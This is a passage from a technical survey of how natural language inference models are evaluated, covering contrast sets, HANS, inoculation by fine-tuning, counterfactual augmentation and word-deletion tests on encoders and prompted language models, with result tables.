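Only problems whose premise and hypothesis share a replaceable word can become seeds, and models are more accurate on the MNLI seeds than on MNLI as a whole. This selection does not create an artificial drop in accuracy, because the researchers didn't choose seeds by whether a particular model had answered them correctly. However, the conclusion applies only to problems of this kind. Harder MNLI problems, in which premise and hypothesis often share fewer words, might produce more inconsistency or less.

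The language models in the revised version are small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and were tested on only a subsample of the seeds. Zgreabăn and colleagues mention the lack of larger models as a limitation. Their claim that poor generalisation occurs across sizes and architectures therefore doesn't extend to the much larger language models in wide use by 2026.

#### The researchers' best reply

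Zgreabăn and colleagues reply that sample accuracy hides the problem they want to measure. Models get nearly all variants of the easy seeds right, which offsets their failures on variants of other seeds. MERGE also keeps the sentence length, the overlap and most of the artefacts, so a model that fails does so with its usual shortcuts still available.

This is a good argument that the models are inconsistent, and the flip rate and the gaps at the 90 percent threshold support it. But the models may have been just as inconsistent on the original problems, so it doesn't show that they became worse on the variants. The expected loss is about one point for someone who asks a model one version of a question, but it is larger for someone who needs the same answer to every version, and depends on the number of versions.

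### SpaceNLI, where the measure began

MERGE takes its measure from SpaceNLI, the test of spatial reasoning described earlier. Models differ more in how consistently they handle replacements on SpaceNLI than on MERGE. To build SpaceNLI, Abzianidze and colleagues started with 56 examples from the linguistic literature, then revised and added problems until they had 160. They had to specify which people or things could fill each placeholder.

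Replacing nouns can change the label even when the preposition stays the same. People tend to judge that a school opposite a house is not far from it, but when Cindi is opposite a cat, they more often leave open whether she is far from it. Abzianidze and colleagues therefore built a small world of 171 people, animals, objects and places, sorted by type and size, and allowed only suitable combinations. MERGE has no such information and uses the masked language models to exclude poor matches.

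In an early check, all three annotators agreed with the intended label for 79 percent of the generated problems. After the researchers removed patterns with low agreement, the figure was 97 percent. The table gives the results for seven fine-tuned models. The two versions of DeBERTa-v3-large differ in their training data.

| Model | Average on SNLI and MNLI | SpaceNLI, sample accuracy | 95% threshold | 100% threshold |
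|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, version 1 | 91.8 | 59.6 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, version 2 | 90.3 | 66.5 | 44.4 | 33.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 90.8 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 36.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.7 | 54.1 | 42.5 | 36.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| BART-large | 90.4 | 55.4 | 39.4 | 29.4 |
| XLNet-large | 90.3 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 30.0 |

The fall from about 90 percent to between 54 and 67 percent is not a drop from seeds to variants. SNLI and MNLI contain few problems that need this kind of spatial reasoning, so the models may not have learned it. They did especially badly on problems with "between", averaging 41.6 percent accuracy.

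The difference between sample accuracy and the score at the 95 percent threshold, which ranges from 10 to 22 points, is better evidence of sensitivity to words. In one pattern, someone has hidden one object behind another, which entails that the first object is not in the second. RoBERTa gave the correct label an average probability of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across different nouns. Its answer therefore depended heavily on which nouns were used, although they don't affect the inference.

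Abzianidze and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a few examples of each pattern and tested it on other examples of the same patterns. A version already trained on several NLI datasets gained 14 points from one example per pattern. It needed at least five to reach a high score, and with 20 it was over 99 percent accurate. The gains from further examples with different nouns suggest that it hadn't learned the general pattern from a single example. Training can remove most of the sensitivity to nouns within known patterns, but because every test pattern also occurred in training, the experiment doesn't show whether the model had learned to reason about space.

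## Training experiments that look for the cause of a drop

A model may fail on edited problems because it can't learn what they require, or because its training data didn't cover it. The score alone doesn't show which. RoBERTa-large got most of the generated problems with "may" wrong after training on MNLI, but nearly all of them right after training on similar variants, so it could learn to answer them.

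To find out whether a drop comes from the training data or the model, researchers change the training data and keep the model and the test fixed. If adding a few suitable examples restores the score, the model was able to learn what it needed for the test but had not learned it from the original data. That may still be much narrower than the ability the test was built to measure. If the score stays low, the model is a more likely cause, though the added examples may have been too few or too uniform.

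### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a procedure for any test on which models do badly, which they call a challenge dataset:

1. Train a model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the original test and the challenge test.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples (at most 1,000), and stop when accuracy on the original development set no longer improves.
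3. Measure both accuracies again.

They distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | Original test | Challenge test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays high | Rises to about the original level | The training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a basic weakness |
| 3 | Falls | May or may not rise | The two datasets conflict, for example in their artefacts or their mix of labels |

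They tried the procedure on ESIM and the decomposable attention model, using five of the six stress tests by Naik and colleagues. They left out the antonymy test because all its pairs are contradictions, so a model trained on it would only learn to answer "contradiction" every time.

| Stress test | Effect of the extra training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ESIM closed over 90 percent of the gap with 100 examples | 1 |
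| Negation | ESIM closed over 90 percent of the gap with 100 examples | 1 |
| Spelling errors | Neither model closed much of the gap | 2 |
| Length mismatch | Neither model closed much of the gap, which was only 2.5 points for ESIM | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples and decomposable attention with 750, but both lost accuracy on MNLI | 3 |

The overlap and negation tests each add a fixed tautology to every hypothesis. A hundred examples, less than 0.03 percent of the MNLI training set, are enough to teach a model to ignore a fixed phrase but far too few to teach it how negation works. The original drops on these two tests are therefore weak evidence that the models could not draw inferences.

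Outcome 2 is also weaker evidence than its interpretation suggests. On the length test, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa lost 2 to 2.5 points, about as much as ESIM, so the small gap may be due more to the test than to ESIM's design. The spelling result is more convincing, because a version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter did no better. However, that result applies to two models from before BERT and to at most 1,000 examples.

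The numerical test shows how a model can recover without learning the intended skill. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, which never compare two numbers, give the right label for 82 percent of its 7,596 problems:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such problems.
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 problems.
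- If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 problems.

A model that learns these rules can be expected to lose accuracy on ordinary MNLI problems, where "more than" in a hypothesis does not make the pair neutral. Neither the original drop nor the recovery on this test shows whether ESIM can do arithmetic.

For each number of examples, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one that scored best on the challenge test itself, which slightly favours a finding of recovery.

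### HANS and its templates

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from a guess about what models learn. They suspected three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that often give the right answer in MNLI:

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | Example where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
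| Subsequence | Any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

The MNLI training set contains little evidence against the overlap heuristic, which assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. 2,158 examples support the heuristic and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the heuristic.

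HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test set of sentences generated from templates, not edited copies of existing problems. It therefore has no seeds, so the gap between a model's MNLI and HANS scores is not a drop in the sense used for variants. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, with 1,000 examples per template. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart.

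McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, then trained the same four on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates. The HANS figures below are percentages averaged over the three heuristics.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI after extra training | Entailment after | Non-entailment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72.4 | 99 | 2 | 66.0 | 96 | 67 |
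| ESIM | 77.3 | 99 | 1 | 77.6 | 100 | 100 |
| SPINN | 67.0 | 95 | 6 | 63.9 | 97 | 97 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 97 | 12 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 |

Before the extra training, all four models answered "entailment" almost every time. Their overall accuracy was therefore close to 50 percent, which could look like guessing if the two labels were not reported separately. Crowd workers, by contrast, were right 76 percent of the time, with similar accuracy on both labels, and three linguists were right 97 percent of the time. The sentences are harder than those in MNLI, but that cannot explain why the models made almost all their errors where the heuristics gave the wrong answer.

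ESIM and BERT recovered completely without losing accuracy on MNLI, which suggests that the training data caused the drop. Other evidence supports this explanation for BERT. Earlier work had shown that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects well enough to choose the right verb form, but on the HANS problems where the subject and object trade places, it got none right after training on MNLI. BERT probably had the grammatical information but had not learned that this information matters for inference.

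The decomposable attention model still got only 26 percent of the non-entailed overlap problems right after the extra training. It ignores word order, so it receives the same information from "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". This limit is in the model, and more examples of the same kind can't remove it.

#### Templates left out of training

A model can reach 100 percent accuracy by learning which template has which label. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models, each time leaving out 6 of the 30 templates and testing on those. The table shows some of BERT's results, but the averages are over all 30 templates.

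| Template left out | Label | MNLI only | MNLI and other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| The judges said that the actor thanked the doctor. / The actor thanked the doctor. | Non-entailment | 22 | 98 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
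| The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100 | 0 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Average of 15 templates | Non-entailment | 12 | 56 |
| Average of 15 templates | Entailment | 98 | 73 |

Across all 30 templates, BERT's accuracy rose from 55 to 64 percent, far less than the rise to 100 percent when every template also occurred in training. The results on passive sentences show why the gain was smaller. When the only passive premises in the training data were ones that did not entail their hypotheses, BERT got every example with an entailing passive premise wrong, although it had got them all right before. It seems to have learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

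Some of the improvement carried over to other material. On a set of comparisons between animals and people, with different words and grammar, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences and from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. The HANS result therefore suggests that MNLI had not taught BERT to reject the heuristics and that BERT could learn to do so in part, though less fully than its perfect score after training implies.

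### Varying one property between training and test

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, raised the same objection to inoculation. If the added examples and the test come from the same source, accuracy may recover only because the model has learned that source. They therefore vary one chosen property between the two and keep the rest as similar as possible.

They wrote templates based on MNLI premises for two kinds of inference:

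- **Dative alternation:** "The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land" entails "The allies have promised to lend some of their land to Italy".
- **Numerical reasoning:** "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" entails "My marriage lasted more than 2 years" and contradicts "My marriage lasted less than 5 years".

A BERT model trained on MNLI scored 84.7 percent on MNLI's development set, 50.8 percent on the dative problems and 39.8 percent on the numerical ones. After training on up to 4,000 dative examples, it got about 90 percent of the dative contradictions right, compared with almost none before. It needed about 10,000 numerical examples to do well on the numerical problems and was nearly perfect with 100,000. Its MNLI accuracy fell by about 2 points after the dative training and by up to 6.5 after the numerical training. Setting these losses aside, the gains would suggest,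 on the usual reading of inoculation experiments, that MNLI lacked such examples.

The controlled comparisons gave a more detailed picture:

| Property that differed | Dative alternation | Numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the sentences | Training on simple sentences worked less well for complex ones | Differences of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples |
| Main verb | Little effect | Not tested |
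| Range of numbers | Not applicable | Below 70 percent on new ranges, even after 20,000 examples |

In the last comparison, the training numbers ranged from 30 to 49, and the test numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the model mostly memorised pairs of numbers and has an inherent weakness in learning the rule. Memorisation is plausible, because the training range contains only 190 pairs of different numbers.

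The word "inherent" is harder to justify. The numbers in the earlier experiment ranged from 2 to 999, which allows about 498,000 pairs. If spread evenly, 100,000 examples could cover only a fifth of those pairs, yet the model was nearly perfect on the test. It may therefore be able to learn more of the rule from a wider range of numbers. Still, the result shows that recovery on one set of numerical problems is poor evidence of numerical reasoning in general.

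Later work on formal logic also supports the objection. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) trained language models to decide whether sets of simple English sentences, such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", are consistent with each other. The training and test sentences used different nouns and verbs. The models scored well, but further tests suggested that they had adapted to the settings of the program that generated the problems instead of learning the logic.

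### When a generalisation test is fair

Before blaming a model for failing on new number ranges, it helps to know whether its training data contained enough information for it to succeed. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, give a formal condition for this that applies to tasks whose answer can be computed step by step up a tree.

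A composition tree C = (T, Dom, Func) consists of an ordered tree T, a set Dom(a) of possible values for each node a, and a function Func(a) that computes the value of each non-leaf node a from the values of its children. C realises a function F if computing the node values from the leaves up to the root always gives the output of F. The training set D consists of pairs (x, Y), where x gives the values of the leaves and Y gives the correct value at every non-leaf node.

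D is fair with respect to F if there is a composition tree C that realises F and meets this condition:

for every non-leaf node a and every input i to Func(a), there is a pair (x, Y) in D for which Func(a) receives i when C is computed on x

Geiger and colleagues define fairness by whether a simple program can solve the whole task by memorising the result of each step in the training data. The data must therefore show each step of the calculation with every input that step can receive, but need not include every combination of steps.

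Their small example uses sentences of propositional logic with the values true (T) and false (F). The sign ¬ reverses a value, ε leaves it unchanged, and A ⇒ B is false only if A is true and B is false. There are eight sentences of the form "value ⇒ operator value". Four of them make a fair training set:

| Training sentence | Value on the right | Input to ⇒ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | T, F | F |
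| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T, T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | F, F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | F, T | T |

Both ε and ¬ occur with T and with F, and ⇒ receives all four possible inputs. The test sentence T ⇒ ¬T does not occur in training, but its steps do. The third row shows that ¬T is F, and the first shows that T ⇒ F is F. Without the third row, the training data would not show what ¬T is, so the test would be unfair.

For NLI, Geiger and colleagues built artificial sentences from quantifiers, negation, adjectives, nouns, adverbs and verbs. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The 500,000 training examples met the fairness condition, and the models also received the correct relation for each pair of matching phrases. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

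| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| Tree network | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| LSTM | 98.4 | 52.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| Aligned tree network | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| Aligned tree network with a richer combining function | 99.9 | 90.3 |

The four standard models failed even though the data contained everything they needed. The two aligned networks, which combine premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase along a tree that the researchers supplied, did much better but were not perfect. Doubling the size of the word representations made almost no difference, so Geiger and colleagues attribute the failures to the architecture.

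Missing data can't explain these failures, so they are stronger evidence of a model's limits than a drop on SNLI. But fairness guarantees only that a learner with the right composition tree can succeed. A standard model without that tree may find another rule that fits the training examples equally well. The experiment also included no pretrained models, because its words were artificial symbols. Nobody knows the complete composition tree for ordinary English, so fairness can't be checked for SNLI or MNLI.

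### Does training on edited problems help on other tests?

If edited problems teach a model to infer better, training on them should raise its accuracy on other NLI tests. Huang and colleagues compared RoBERTa models trained on three sets, with 20 models per set: 8,300 pairs that included the crowd workers' edits of SNLI, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 seeds alone.

On MNLI, the models trained with edits did better than those trained on the seeds alone, but no better than those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Variety is one likely reason, since the set with edits contains about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the seeds. Adding the edits to the seeds made the models less robust on the negation stress test, where they did worse than both other groups.

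Training that reduced the drop on the workers' edits did not also help on MNLI, as it should have if the drop reflected a general weakness in inference. A good part of the drop therefore seems specific to how the workers edited.

#### Why incomplete edits can do harm

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how training on edited examples can make a model worse. Suppose a hypothesis is that two children are eating something, and workers change "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. A model trained on the pair learns that the verb matters. But because "two" appears with both labels, the model may also learn to ignore the number and then miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

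A linear model makes the distinction between robust and spurious features precise. The label y is 1 or −1. Robust features average yμᵣ, and their link with the label always holds. Spurious features average yμₛ, and their link with the label can disappear in new data. Both predict the label in ordinary training data, so a model trained on that data uses both.

A complete edit reverses the label and all robust features but leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each spurious value then occurs equally often with both labels, so the model gives it no weight. But if the edit changes only some of the robust features, the rest stay the same while the label changes, just as spurious features do, and the model gives them no weight either.

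Suppose that all features have a variance of 1 around their averages, that μᵣ and μₛ have length 1, and that *a* is the squared length of the part of μᵣ that the edits cover. With unlimited data, the average squared difference from the output of an ideal model that uses only robust features works out as follows:

without edits: 1/6

with edits: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Complete edits (*a* = 1) reduce the difference to zero, but the edits do more harm than good if *a* is less than 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77.

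They then sorted the workers' SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and their 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each column of the table shows results on a test set with one type of edit.

| Training data | Replaced word | Inserted words | Replaced phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
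| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on examples with inserted words raised accuracy on that type of edit by 4.4 points but lowered it on negation by 14.3 points. Training on replaced phrases transferred best to other types, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with them. Among training sets of 1,400 examples, those covering more types of edit gave higher accuracy on MNLI. Edited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than ordinary data only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, which suggests that further edits mostly repeated the same few types.

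The edits also strengthened some existing artefacts. Hypotheses with a negation were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited pairs than in the seeds. RoBERTa scored 49.6 percent on the negation stress test after training with edits, compared with 57.5 percent after training on ordinary pairs.

These results make it hard to generalise from a single drop in accuracy. A model can improve on one type of edit while getting worse on another, so its score on a contrast set depends on which types of edit it contains.

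#### Recovery on a generated contrast set

Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, reports that further training on edited problems almost completely restored accuracy. He used Li and colleagues' grammar-based method to generate 14,363 edited SNLI problems with changed labels. ELECTRA-small, trained on SNLI, scored 89.8 percent on the SNLI test and 74.9 percent on the edited problems. After further training on a fifth of the edited problems, it scored 90.7 percent on the rest and 89.3 percent on SNLI. Most of the gain came from the first 1,500 examples.

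This is outcome 1 in Liu and colleagues' terms, so the original drop does not show that ELECTRA-small cannot learn such problems. Petrov concludes that the model learned patterns better suited to understanding language. But the training and test problems came from the same generator, and he did not test the model on any other set of edits. Experts rejected about a quarter of the changed labels in Li and colleagues' set. If Petrov's labels are as doubtful, a model that matches 90.7 percent of them has partly learned the generator's rules. Petrov also doesn't report how common each label is, though he notes that a skewed set could teach a model to give the most common answer.

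### Should failure out of distribution measure progress?

Training experiments can show why a score fell, but not whether the field should use such scores to measure progress. Bowman and Dahl argue that the field should not abandon in-distribution tests for ones that current models are sure to fail. They mainly criticize adversarial filtering, which keeps only the problems that some model gets wrong. Their argument has four premises, which apply to contrast sets to different degrees.

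1. **A benchmark should show which system is better at the task.** Defenders of contrast sets accept this. Bowman and Dahl add that a clear gain on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other valid test of the same task and kind of text. By that standard, a model that gains on SNLI but not on well-made variants of SNLI problems gives reason to doubt SNLI.

2. **Selecting problems that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.** This is convincing for filtered tests such as ANLI, but Gardner and colleagues don't keep only the problems that a model gets wrong.

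3. **Filtering rewards models for being different.** A new model can score well by making different errors from the model used for filtering, because the problems that would expose its errors are not in the test. This doesn't apply to edits written without a model. It does apply to a lesser degree if the writers look at a model's answers while they work.

4. **The faults of current benchmarks can be repaired directly, within in-distribution testing.** For Bowman and Dahl, this means better coverage, reliable labels, more problems and separate checks for social bias. They accept that it will be difficult and expensive. Ten labels for each of 500,000 examples would cost more than a million dollars, even on optimistic assumptions.

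The best reply concerns the fourth premise. It comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, which shares several authors with the original work on contrast sets but isn't a direct answer to Bowman and Dahl. Suppose that a word should reveal nothing about which of two labels is right, but that writers discard a share *r* of the examples in which it occurs with one of them. For every example that remains with the favoured label, 1 − r remain with the other. The favoured label's share is then

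1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.8, this is 83 percent. The formula doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the artefact in both the training and test sets. An in-distribution test will still give higher scores to models that use the artefact.

Edits can remove such artefacts only under certain conditions. If changes to different features are independent of each other, the practical way to remove the artefacts is to change the label in about half of the edits. For the median word in the BoolQ contrast sets, 43 percent of the edits it occurred in changed the label, and most of the artefacts disappeared. In the film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the artefacts remained about as strong as before. The crowd workers' edits of SNLI also always changed the label, which fits the reversed cues in their revised premises.

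Bowman and Dahl already accept part of this reply. They name contrast sets as a promising way to improve a benchmark, because experts can fill gaps in data that crowd workers wrote. They still worry that experts tend to test what they already find interesting, which is a poor guide to a whole task. Contrast sets reduce this risk by starting from existing problems, but experts still choose which problems to edit and how. Most contrast sets are also far smaller than the few thousand problems that Bowman and Dahl consider enough to detect a one-point gain.

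Researchers still disagree about whether it is legitimate for a model to use a cue that works in a given kind of text. For example, "amazing" occurs more often in positive film reviews, so using it helps a system that sorts reviews. Gardner and colleagues agree in *Competency Problems*, but they want to exclude such cues when the aim is to measure understanding of language, because a competent reader would not rely on one word. For that aim, a drop in accuracy on edits that break the cue is useful evidence. If the aim is accuracy on reviews as people write them, the in-distribution score is more relevant, and the drop mainly indicates what could happen when the text changes.

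## Deleted words, new items and agreement between tests in language models

The edits discussed so far leave enough information to solve the problem, so a large drop is the sign of trouble. If an edit removes words that a reader needs, accuracy should fall towards chance, and a small drop is the suspicious result. Here is what remains of one MNLI problem after a program deleted all its nouns:

- Premise: "The had been found in a in the."
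- Hypothesis: "The that was in the was powdered."

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted one word class at a time from MNLI to see how much a model's accuracy depends on each class. BERT scored 83.7 percent on the intact problems and 69.8 percent without nouns. On one problem labeled neutral, BERT still gave that label after the deletion. Talman and colleagues concluded that the model must use cues that remain after the deletion.

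A model can still give the right label after words are deleted because it relies on artefacts, but some of these right answers have a reasonable basis. "Neutral" is a sensible label for a pair that nobody can understand. In other pairs, the remaining words still carry part of the meaning. For example, deletion reduced one premise to "To be sure, not all are" and its hypothesis to "Every single is a", but "not all" and "every" are enough to suggest the right label, contradiction.

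Talman and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa-large on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. In the first of its three rounds, removing nouns lowered accuracy from 73.8 to 43.7 percent. The drop on MNLI was 13.9 points, and they took the larger drop on ANLI as evidence that it is the better test. In the other two rounds, accuracy fell by only 12.9 and 12.0 points, because it was not far above chance to begin with. The comparison is clearer with R, the share of above-chance performance retained, which was 72 percent on MNLI, 26 percent in the first round of ANLI, 17 percent in the second and below zero in the third.

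Deleting nouns also removes more words from ANLI problems, because their premises are longer. A problem from the first round loses about 28 nouns, compared with about 8 in MNLI. A follow-up, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), extended the deletions to other language tasks and found a similar drop of 15 points for RoBERTa-base on MNLI.

### Eight language models without nouns

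These encoders were trained on MNLI, so they could have learned its artefacts. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the same kind of test on eight language models that answer from a prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on intact problems, and R after deleting all nouns or all verbs. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| System | MNLI, intact | R without nouns | R without verbs | ANLI, intact | R without nouns | R without verbs |
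|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 81 | 56.1 | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 74 | 75.2 | 29 | 60 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 79 | 61.6 | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 76 | 51.4 | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 66 | 55.6 | 25 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71 | 71.4 | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 64 | 57.7 | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 50 | 63.6 | 23 | 47 |
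| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 60 | 77.9 | 38 | 68 |

When nouns were deleted from the problems, every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. When the words were shuffled, six of the language models kept 32 to 52 percent on MNLI and 2 to 26 percent on ANLI. Size made little difference to the share kept. OLMo 3 32B and OLMo 3 7B kept almost the same share on MNLI without nouns, although the 32B model was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI problems.

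Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the contrast comes from the datasets, not the models. Their results for other word classes suggest that the datasets' subject matter contributes as well as their artefacts. With numbers deleted, the four models with openly available weights (Qwen, Muse Glimmer and the two OLMo models) kept 96 to 98 percent on MNLI but 65 to 71 percent on ANLI. With adverbs deleted, they kept less on MNLI (73 to 77 percent) than on ANLI (82 to 84 percent). ANLI problems seem to depend more on names and figures, so deleting nouns may remove more of the information needed to solve them.

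Seeing examples with deleted words helped encoders handle such text, but it didn't help language models. RoBERTa scored 72.8 percent on MNLI without nouns after ordinary training and 77.7 percent after training on problems without nouns. OLMo 3 32B kept 72 percent of its above-chance performance whether the five solved examples in its prompt were intact or had no nouns.

### Centred accuracy

For six of the eight language models, R is based on centred accuracy, which is calculated after subtracting each label's average score. This corrects for the shift towards one answer that deletions can cause. Muse Glimmer, for example, gave the same answer to 63 percent of the intact MNLI problems and to 96 percent of those without nouns. The scores below are made up to illustrate the calculation.

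| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all problems without nouns | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| One problem | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The raw answer is "neutral", as it is for most problems. But the score for contradiction is unusually high for this model, so the corrected answer is "contradiction".

The correction can change conclusions. On MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R is 22 percent by raw accuracy and 49 percent after correction. The raw figure is lower than the model's corrected R for ANLI, while the corrected figure is about twice that R. For Qwen3.8-27B, the correction reduced the drop on MNLI from 25.9 to 20.4 points but barely changed the drop in the first round of ANLI, from 32.3 to 32.8. Raw scores would therefore have understated the contrast between the two datasets.

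Centred accuracy measures how much information a model's scores contain, not how often a user would get the right answer. Someone who asks a single question gets the raw answer, because the correction needs the scores for the whole test. The correction works best when the labels are about equally common. On a test made up mostly of entailments, it would remove part of a justified preference for "entailment".

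Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This could mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on MNLI's artefacts, but the evidence is weak. Grok returns no scores for its answers, so its figures are uncorrected, and DeepSeek's results show that an uncorrected figure for MNLI can be far too low. Grok also answered only 400 problems per task, which gives its R of 43 percent a standard error of 6 to 7 points. Mistral Large 3, the other model without a correction, had the next smallest difference between the two tasks, 36 against 23 percent.

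### Have the models memorised the test?

MNLI has been online for years, so a language model may have read its problems, with their labels, during training. If it recognises a damaged problem, it could recall the label without understanding what remains. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- **Guessing a hidden word.** Qwen3.8-27B recovered a hidden word in 29 percent of MNLI problems and in 27 to 34 percent of ANLI problems, depending on the round. In a first version, the word could also appear in the other sentence of the pair, and the rate on MNLI was 56 percent, mostly because the model could copy it.
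- **Scores for rare words.** A model that has read a text tends to find even its unusual words fairly likely. By this measure, OLMo 3 32B was most familiar with the first two rounds of ANLI, not with MNLI.
- **Counting overlaps.** OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could search an earlier version of it for 13-word sequences from the test problems. They found 21 percent of the MNLI premises, but 72, 71 and 34 percent of the premises in the three rounds of ANLI.

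If familiarity with the premises made models robust, models should have done better on damaged ANLI problems than on damaged MNLI problems. The researchers also compared problems with and without a known premise within each dataset. Seven of the 80 comparisons had a 95 percent confidence interval that excluded zero, with differences in both directions. About four would be expected to do so by chance alone.

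This is better evidence about whether the models had seen the premises than about whether they had memorised the answers. Many ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, where they appear without the hypotheses or labels. Hypotheses would be better evidence because people wrote them for the dataset, but the search found only 18 of MNLI's 448 longer hypotheses, too few for a comparison. The search would also miss reworded copies. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the counts come from another developer's training data. RoBERTa's results are a separate argument against memorisation, because it shows the same contrast between the datasets after learning from MNLI's training problems rather than its test problems.

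### Can artefacts explain it?

Alternatively, the models may use artefacts that survive the deletion. The researchers trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, as in the 2018 studies, and called the problems it got right "easy". It scored 54.3 percent on MNLI. If the models rely on the same cues as this classifier, their accuracy should drop less on easy problems, unless the edit deletes those cues.

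When the researchers deleted nouns, three of the eight models lost less accuracy on easy problems than on hard ones. The difference was 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", "no" and "never", the same models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The other five models did not show this pattern consistently. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy problems without nouns, the opposite of the prediction. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference under any edit. The researchers suggest that these models may use cues the classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap, and accept that they cannot rule out that the models memorised MNLI.

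A model can also be robust because it has learned about the subject. BioASQ pairs yes/no questions about biomedicine with passages of evidence. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. Yet five language models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance without the evidence, measured by how well their scores separated "yes" from "no". With the premise removed, GPT-4o kept 37 percent on ANLI and only 26 percent on MNLI, possibly because it had learned facts that the ANLI hypotheses mention.

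### New problems with and without the usual cues

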